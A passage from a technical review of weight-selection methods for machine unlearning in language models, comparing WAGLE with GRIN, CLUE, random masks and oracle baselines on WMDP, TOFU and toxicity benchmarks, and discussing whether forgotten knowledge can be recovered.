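In the original tests, RMU reduced Zephyr's accuracy to 31.2 percent on biology and 28.2 percent on cybersecurity, and left its MMLU score at 57.1. RMU did better on all three than GradDiff with WAGLE. NPO with WAGLE reduced biology accuracy by one point more than RMU did, but its MMLU score was almost seven points worse. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives similar figures for RMU on the same model: 28.8, 28.0 and 56.9.

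These numbers come from separate experiments with different training settings and numbers of runs. But the starting scores in the original RMU tests and in *WAGLE* agree to within a fraction of a point, so differences in the tests are unlikely to explain the gap. RMU's MMLU average stayed high even though its scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material, fell sharply. Jia and colleagues report no scores for individual subjects, so WAGLE may have caused similar drops.

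### Harry Potter and toxic replies

For the two smaller tasks, Jia and colleagues used PO with Llama 2. In one, they trained the model on the Harry Potter books and then tried to stop it from reproducing them. The overlap between the model's continuations and the real text, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 0.165 before unlearning to 0.074 with dense PO and 0.043 with WAGLE. With instructions that the model hadn't seen during unlearning, WAGLE's score was 0.048. Its average accuracy on eight general tasks was 60.5 percent, slightly lower than the 60.9 percent with dense PO.

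Lower overlap may reflect more consistent refusal. In the paper's example, the model trained with dense PO continues the story, while the one trained with PO and WAGLE replies that it can't generate copyrighted content.

On the toxicity task, WAGLE had the lowest scores on both sets of test prompts, with 0.054 and 0.067 against 0.066 and 0.092 for dense PO. It did worse than dense PO on all three measures of utility. Its accuracy was 61.3 percent against 62.3 on the general tasks, and 26.4 against 27.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 8.75 against 8.72. On these two tasks, unlike on WMDP, WAGLE improved forgetting but did not consistently protect other abilities.

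### GRIN: a ratio instead of a product

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, tested WAGLE against their own method. Its score, called GRI, divides one gradient by the other:

$$\frac{|g_{f,i}|}{|g_{r,i}|+\varepsilon}.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by values near zero. A large retain gradient lowers a weight's GRI score but usually raises its WAGLE score when $\gamma$ is small. For the two invented weights in the earlier example, GRI would rank A first, with a ratio of about 200 to B's 20, while WAGLE with $\gamma=10^{-6}$ ranks B first. The full method, GRIN, also adds random noise to the selected weights before unlearning begins.

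The WMDP experiments used Zephyr-7B and only the cybersecurity material. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and a dash means no reported result.

| Weights updated | NPO: cybersecurity | NPO: MMLU | GradDiff: cybersecurity | GradDiff: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 58.5 | 45.0 | 58.5 |
| All | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.2 | 58.0 |
| Random | 34.0 | 58.0 | 26.1 | 57.7 |
| Largest forget gradients | 27.4 | 56.5 | – | – |
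| Wanda | – | – | 27.6 | 56.2 |
| LoRA | – | – | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Last layers | – | – | 45.0 | 58.5 |
| WAGLE | 27.4 | 56.2 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| GRI | 28.0 | 57.0 | 26.1 | 58.2 |
| All, with noise | 27.5 | 57.4 | – | – |
| WAGLE, with noise | 29.0 | 56.8 | – | – |
| GRIN | 26.0 | 57.7 | 25.2 | 58.0 |

With GradDiff, WAGLE did worse than both dense unlearning and a random mask on both tests. With NPO, it forgot slightly more than dense unlearning and kept slightly less. These differences are small, and the baseline matters more. Dense NPO kept MMLU at 57.1 percent in Anjarlekar and Pombra's experiment but reduced it to 37.5 percent in *WAGLE*. The experiments aren't equivalent, because Anjarlekar and Pombra removed one subject instead of two, which is easier, and used cybersecurity text as their retain set. Still, dense unlearning doesn't always cause the heavy damage that WAGLE appeared to prevent,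 and when it causes little, a mask can't preserve much more.

Anjarlekar and Pombra's measures on TOFU included keyword accuracy. A small language model extracts the key facts from each true answer, and keyword accuracy is the percentage of them that also appear in the unlearned model's answer. An answer that only shares a few words with the true one is less likely to score well on this measure than on ROUGE-L, but gibberish still counts as perfect forgetting. The results below are for forgetting 10 percent of TOFU's authors.

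| Weights updated | PO: forgotten | PO: retained | GradDiff: forgotten | GradDiff: retained | NPO: forgotten | NPO: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 87.0 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 0.7 | 32.7 |
| Random | 2.7 | 86.6 | 39.5 | 61.0 | 11.0 | 33.0 |
| Largest forget gradients | 3.4 | 88.5 | 46.1 | 70.1 | 0.2 | 15.2 |
| WAGLE | 3.6 | 91.3 | 40.0 | 66.5 | 0.6 | 16.6 |
| GRI | 1.6 | 93.3 | 57.0 | 78.0 | 7.0 | 30.0 |
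| GRIN | 1.5 | 93.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 12.0 | 34.0 |

With PO and GradDiff, WAGLE preserved more knowledge of the retained authors than dense unlearning did, but also more knowledge of the forgotten ones. With NPO, WAGLE halved keyword accuracy on the retained authors and barely improved forgetting. This contradicts Jia and colleagues, who found a utility gain with the same unlearning method and benchmark. GRI clearly beat WAGLE only with PO. With GradDiff, GRI retained more than WAGLE, but largely because it forgot less.

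The comparison may be unfair to WAGLE. Anjarlekar and Pombra searched for the best selection ratio among 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, so they tried only the bottom of the range that WAGLE's developers recommend. They considered higher ratios too close to updating every weight. They don't report which $\gamma$ they used, although it determines what the score measures. Their results are averages of three runs, again reported without spreads.

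Some figures in the paper's supplementary tables also look wrong. When the model had to forget 5 percent of the authors, all ten utility scores for GRIN were identical to those for the random mask. The ten scores for dense unlearning were the same at 1 percent and 5 percent. These are probably copying errors, and they make the results for smaller forget sets hard to use.

Anjarlekar and Pombra also tested toxicity. On Zephyr, perplexity rose from 9.8 to 42.5 with WAGLE, 71.5 with dense PO and 30.0 with a random mask. All three increases indicate severe damage, whereas perplexity hardly changed in the WAGLE paper's own toxicity experiment, which used Llama 2.

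### CLUE: separating weights that serve both purposes

In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that methods like WAGLE train all important weights in the same way. CLUE first finds the circuits for the forget and retain sets, meaning the connected parts of the network that produce the model's answers. It then translates both circuits into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to find which neurons to change to disable the forget circuit while preserving the retain circuit. CLUE trains neurons that serve only the forget set with the forget loss alone, and conflicting neurons, which both circuits need, with both losses.

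The experiments covered three tasks, which were the two WMDP subjects on Zephyr-7B and toxic replies on Llama 2. Each task had four alternative retain sets, one each on pronouns, sentiment, textual entailment and Boolean logic, giving 12 comparisons. Chen and colleagues ran each comparison five times and report standard deviations below 0.01.

WAGLE kept more accuracy than dense PO on both the retained task and unrelated tasks in all 12 comparisons. Its forgetting was better in nine, equal in one and worse in two. CLUE beat WAGLE on both accuracy measures in every comparison and on forgetting in 11, while changing 55 to 58 percent of the weights compared with WAGLE's 90 percent.

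For example, with cybersecurity as the target and sentiment as the retained task, the results were as follows:

| Method | Forgetting (1 − accuracy) | Accuracy on the retained task | Average accuracy on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense PO | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.352 |
| WAGLE | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.384 |
| CLUE | 0.733 | 0.910 | 0.388 |

Accuracy on the unrelated tasks was 0.624 before unlearning, so every method badly damaged abilities outside the single skill in the retain set, more than most developers would accept. Chen and colleagues also tried MMLU as a retain set, which is closer to practical use. CLUE still caused more forgetting than WAGLE, but the two methods had nearly equal utility.

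Chen and colleagues also departed from WAGLE's setup by using PO on WMDP, which WAGLE's developers had avoided partly because it made the model forget irrelevant knowledge too. They gave WAGLE a selection ratio within its recommended range, but they too report no $\gamma$. Their starting value for cybersecurity, 0.445, also looks mislabelled. It is labelled as one minus accuracy but matches the accuracy others measured for the unmodified model.

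### Related methods without a direct comparison

In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) choose the top 75 percent of layers using essentially WAGLE's SNIP term, without the retain term. They report better average forgetting and utility on TOFU than with plain GradDiff, the only unlearning method they compare it with. SimNPO, a later method from the same Michigan State group as WAGLE, changes the forget loss instead of selecting weights. It drops NPO's comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of each text.

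## Does choosing particular weights cause better forgetting?

Choosing particular weights probably doesn't improve forgetting by much. Lee and colleagues tested this directly by letting the same unlearning method update either the weights WAGLE selects or an equal number chosen at random. The random weights gave about as good a balance between forgetting and retaining, and often a better one. In a second experiment, they knew exactly which weights held the knowledge, and restricting unlearning to those weights made no measurable difference. A newer study reports that unlearning in the right place works well and can be harder to reverse, but it has no random control, so it doesn't show that the choice of place caused this success.

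Doubts about localization, the search for the parts of a model responsible for particular knowledge, are older than WAGLE. One popular technique, causal tracing, corrupts a model's input and then restores its internal states one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers it identifies are not reliably the best ones to edit for changing a fact. *WAGLE* treats this finding as a reason to look for a better way of finding the weights. The finding could also mean that no particular set of weights has to change, in which case a better search wouldn't help.

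### WAGLE against random weights

Lee and colleagues used TOFU's 10 percent task to test Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both newer than the Llama 2 used in the WAGLE experiments. A model usually loses other knowledge as it forgets, so comparing methods at a single stopping point can favour one merely because of when it was stopped. The researchers therefore used two measures that account for this trade-off.

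The first builds on extraction strength:

$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k}{|y|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the true answer, and $k$ is the smallest number of its opening tokens the model needs to complete the rest exactly. If a model needs the first two tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.8. Forgetting is one minus the extraction strength on the forget set, and retention is the extraction strength on the retain set. Lee and colleagues ran unlearning until forgetting was nearly complete, then blended the weights of the unlearned model with those of the original in 5 percent steps. AUES is the area under the curve of forgetting against retention for all the blends. A larger area means the model loses less of the knowledge it should keep as it forgets.

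The second measure, MU95, uses the same blends. It is TOFU's own forget quality when the model's utility has fallen to 95 percent of its original value. The scores are evidently logarithms of a p-value, so zero would be a perfect match with a retrained model and more negative numbers are worse.

In the main test, NPO could update only a tenth of the models' value vectors. An MLP's output is a sum,

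$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

in which the input determines the coefficients $m_i$ and the value vectors $v_i$, the presumed store of facts, are learned weights. A tenth of these vectors is a little over 2 percent of all the weights in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model and weights updated | AUES: random | AUES: WAGLE | MU95: random | MU95: WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 10% of value vectors, NPO | 0.529 | 0.525 | −14.87 | −16.61 |
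| OLMo, 10% of value vectors, NPO | 0.582 | 0.517 | −14.13 | −15.17 |
| Llama, 5% of value vectors, NPO | 0.521 | 0.526 | −14.34 | −16.82 |
| Llama, 10% of value vectors, RMU | 0.493 | 0.498 | −18.95 | −19.15 |
| Llama, 80% of individual weights, NPO | 0.536 | 0.532 | −11.40 | −13.54 |

In the main test on Llama, the two AUES scores are effectively tied, since the random results varied by about 0.005 between seeds. On OLMo, the random vectors did clearly better. They also beat two other localization methods on both models and both measures.

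One objection is that Lee and colleagues didn't test WAGLE as it was originally designed. The original method scores individual weights and updates at least 80 percent of them. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores within each value vector, and their formula doesn't take absolute values first, so large positive and negative scores can cancel. They also set $\gamma$ to an estimate of the retain loss's average curvature, whereas Jia and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for TOFU. The learning rates differed too, because Lee and colleagues adjusted them until each model had forgotten almost everything, and the rate for the random vectors was six times higher than WAGLE's.

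The last row of the table addresses most of this, because there Lee and colleagues scored individual weights, updated the top 80 percent and gave both masks the same learning rate. Random weights still did better on both measures. The AUES difference is tiny, but the MU95 gap of about two is far larger than the spread of 0.02 between random seeds. WAGLE did slightly better on AUES in the other two follow-ups, but its MU95 was worse in all five comparisons.

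These results conflict with the WAGLE paper, in which WAGLE beat a random mask with all three unlearning methods. Lee and colleagues' comparison is more informative here because it holds utility fixed and measures forgetting against a retrained model. But they tested their faithful version of WAGLE with only one model, one unlearning method and one selection ratio, while WAGLE's developers tuned the ratio for each task. A better-tuned WAGLE might do better, but it would still have to beat a random mask tuned the same way.

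No method in the table forgot well by TOFU's standard. Llama's score started at −20.37, and even at −11.40 a statistical test would easily distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one.

### When the location is known

WAGLE could have lost because it picks the wrong weights. To separate that from the question of whether location matters at all, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the location:

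1. They trained a model on TOFU's retain set, using all its weights. This model had never seen the forget set and served as the ideal result.
2. They chose a tenth of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, so that everything the model learned about these authors came from changes to the chosen vectors.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by updating those vectors (the oracle) and once by updating an equal number of others.

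The oracle did not significantly outperform the random vectors. It should have if localization helps, because it has the answer that WAGLE and similar methods are designed to find. Two models, four unlearning methods and two measures gave 16 comparisons, each averaged over five seeds. The oracle was ahead in nine and the random vectors in seven, with p-values from 0.31 to 0.72. With NPO on Llama, for example, AUES was 0.619 for the oracle and 0.625 for the random vectors. Five seeds are too few to rule out a small advantage, but a large one would probably have shown up. A smaller experiment on 2,025 invented personal records also found no significant difference, with 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random vectors.

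The oracle might have had an advantage that the unlearning methods couldn't exploit. These methods define success by the model's answers or by activations at one layer, and many settings of the weights can satisfy such a goal. So Lee and colleagues tried a more direct goal, training the model to match the ideal model's MLP outputs at every layer. Updating the randomly chosen vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as updating the vectors that had originally changed.

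The formula for the MLP suggests why, since the output is a sum over thousands of vectors, many of which are active on any given text. If one vector adds something unwanted, unlearning can adjust others to subtract it. The model then gives the desired answers, although the vectors that encode the information are unchanged. Lee and colleagues' measures would count this as successful forgetting because both depend on the model's outputs.

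They acknowledge that they considered only MLPs, and that knowledge may also be stored in the attention layers. They also acknowledge that they trained the forget set into preselected vectors, which no developer would normally do, and that it is unclear whether the result carries over to models that learned with all their weights. They chose 10 percent partly to reduce this worry, because at that size the restricted training worked about as well as training the full model.

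### LACUNA: a case for the right location

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reach a more favourable conclusion about localization. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the profiles of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Ordinary text could update every weight, but each group's personal data could update only its own randomly scattered 5 percent of the eligible weights. The researchers therefore knew which weights held the data to be forgotten, which came from three of the groups, and which held the data to be retained, which came from the other three.

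After unlearning, they checked whether a method had concentrated its changes on the weights that held the forget data. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target region has a higher change score than one from outside it. AUC is 0.5 if the changes are indiscriminate and 1 if they are perfectly targeted. The oracle, OracleGrad, is GradDiff with updates confined to the correct weights, so its high AUC is almost guaranteed. The table shows the results for forgetting email addresses.

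| Method | AUC, 1B / 7B | Forgotten tokens still predicted, 1B / 7B | Change in MMLU points, 1B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2% / 37.1% | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8% / 1.6% | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7% / 9.8% | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6% / 1.6% | −1.2 / −1.5 |

None of the existing methods aimed its changes much better than chance, including AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which are supposed to find the relevant parts of a model first. The oracle forgot almost everything and did little damage. When Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten email addresses, the oracle models leaked the fewest, but with phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was just as resistant to recovery.

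LACUNA did not test WAGLE. LACUNA would be a good place to test it, because one could check directly whether WAGLE's scores are higher for the weights that hold the forget data.

The larger problem is that the paper and its appendix report no control run in which GradDiff updates an equally large random set of weights, or all of them. The "UnMask control" they mention is a reference for calculating AUC. The oracle differs from its competitors in its loss function and training settings, and it leaves about 85 percent of the eligible weights frozen. Any of these could explain part of its success. The 7B results for MemFlex also show that good forgetting doesn't require picking the right weights. MemFlex's AUC was exactly chance, yet it matched the oracle on forgotten tokens and on MMLU. However, it assigned almost no probability to the retained answers, which the oracle preserved, and it was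 highly vulnerable to recovery.

The two studies also stored the retained knowledge differently. Lee and colleagues trained the retain set into all the weights, including the vectors that later stored the forget set, so even a perfect mask couldn't separate the two. In LACUNA, the retained and forgotten profiles are in different weights, so the oracle can't change the weights reserved for the retained profiles, whereas a random mask would include some of them. This should make localization more useful than in an ordinarily trained model, where nothing keeps the two kinds of knowledge apart.

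The findings are therefore compatible, since where knowledge is stored may matter little for removing it from a model's answers but still affect how easily it returns. Lee and colleagues had the right control but didn't test recovery, while Boglioni and colleagues tested recovery without that control. Running LACUNA's recovery test on a model unlearned with GradDiff and a random mask would do much to settle the question.

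### Masks based on the model before unlearning

WAGLE computes its mask once, before unlearning begins. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all four developers of the localization method CLUE, argue that such masks go out of date. They tracked which components of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B mattered for a task as the models trained. These components changed substantially, more in the attention layers than in the MLPs, even on tasks where the model already answered every example correctly. A mask based on the starting model can therefore freeze components that training would later have used.

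They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five tasks, updating either the whole model, only the components they had located, or an equal number of random components. On arithmetic, freezing most of the model gave higher accuracy than updating all of it, but the located components did not do substantially better than random ones. If the located components had been compared only with full training, the benefit of freezing would have looked like a benefit of choosing those components. WAGLE's WMDP results could likewise reflect freezing rather than the choice of weights.

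Unlearning results were somewhat better for localization. The table shows one minus accuracy on the material to forget, and accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions used to represent the abilities to keep. Induction is the skill of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text.

| Components updated | WMDP biology: forgetting | WMDP biology: retained accuracy | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retained accuracy |
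|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

On biology, the located components beat the random ones by two points on forgetting and by 1.6 on retained accuracy. On induction, the two were nearly equal. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to factual knowledge depending more on MLPs, which change less during training, and they call the success of existing methods an "illusion of effectiveness". That phrase seems too harsh for unlearning, where the goal is often to remove factual knowledge. But the advantage is small. The located components improved forgetting by five points over a full update, and random freezing alone accounts for three of those points.

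The study includes WAGLE only in a comparison of methods for learning arithmetic, not for unlearning. The important components shifted less with WAGLE and other gradient-based methods than with most alternatives, and Chen and colleagues infer that gradients may give some indication of which components will matter later. The comparison has no random baseline, so it is weak evidence that WAGLE's ranking predicts this. Chen and colleagues also found that localization worked best when it covered nearly 80 percent of the components, which is where WAGLE's usual range begins. They argue that localization on that scale is hard to distinguish from ordinary training of the full model.

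### Knowledge that shares the same structure

A mask can protect other abilities only if they are separable from the target. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much this matters by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Biology articles could update only this reserved part for a fraction of training that ranged from none to all across the models. The larger the fraction, the more the models' internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects.

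Wybitul and colleagues then made all six models forget biology, without giving the unlearning methods any information about the reserved part. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the models with the most distinct representations did, under two of the three methods. Under the third, it lost 1.3 times as much, a difference within the experiment's uncertainty.

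So much of the damage from unlearning may be determined before anyone chooses a mask. If a weight serves both biology and chemistry, WAGLE can freeze it and leave some biology in place, or update it and risk damaging the chemistry. The experiment doesn't isolate entanglement perfectly, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, because the training procedure could have changed other properties too. One is location, since the procedure concentrates biology in known weights. The models are also tiny by current standards.

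The training procedure suggests that developers could confine sensitive material to chosen weights while the model learns it, instead of searching for it afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues also recommend this.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Forgotten facts can often be recovered. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested four methods that change a model's weights, including NPO, on TOFU. All four had done well on the standard tests, but the researchers could still recover the forgotten facts nearly as often as from a model that had forgotten nothing. The exact rates are uncertain because the recovery test covered only two invented authors and the automated judge agreed with a human check in seven of ten cases. The researchers also presented the findings in a Microsoft Research post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*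 (2026), which covers six unlearning algorithms and three models, also finds that forgotten knowledge is often easy to recover.

Research by Anthropic may explain this. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the cybersecurity questions they could answer before unlearning. With gradient ascent and NPO, the network appeared to form the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output. This suppression resembles the cancelling that could have let Lee and colleagues' random vectors succeed.

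WAGLE adds a mask to methods of this kind, so it probably shares their weakness unless the mask reduces it. *WAGLE* mentions recovery as a concern in its review of earlier work but sets it aside because unlearning is hard enough without an adversary. None of the recovery experiments described here includes WAGLE, so they don't show whether its choice of weights makes forgetting hold up better after further training or after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory.
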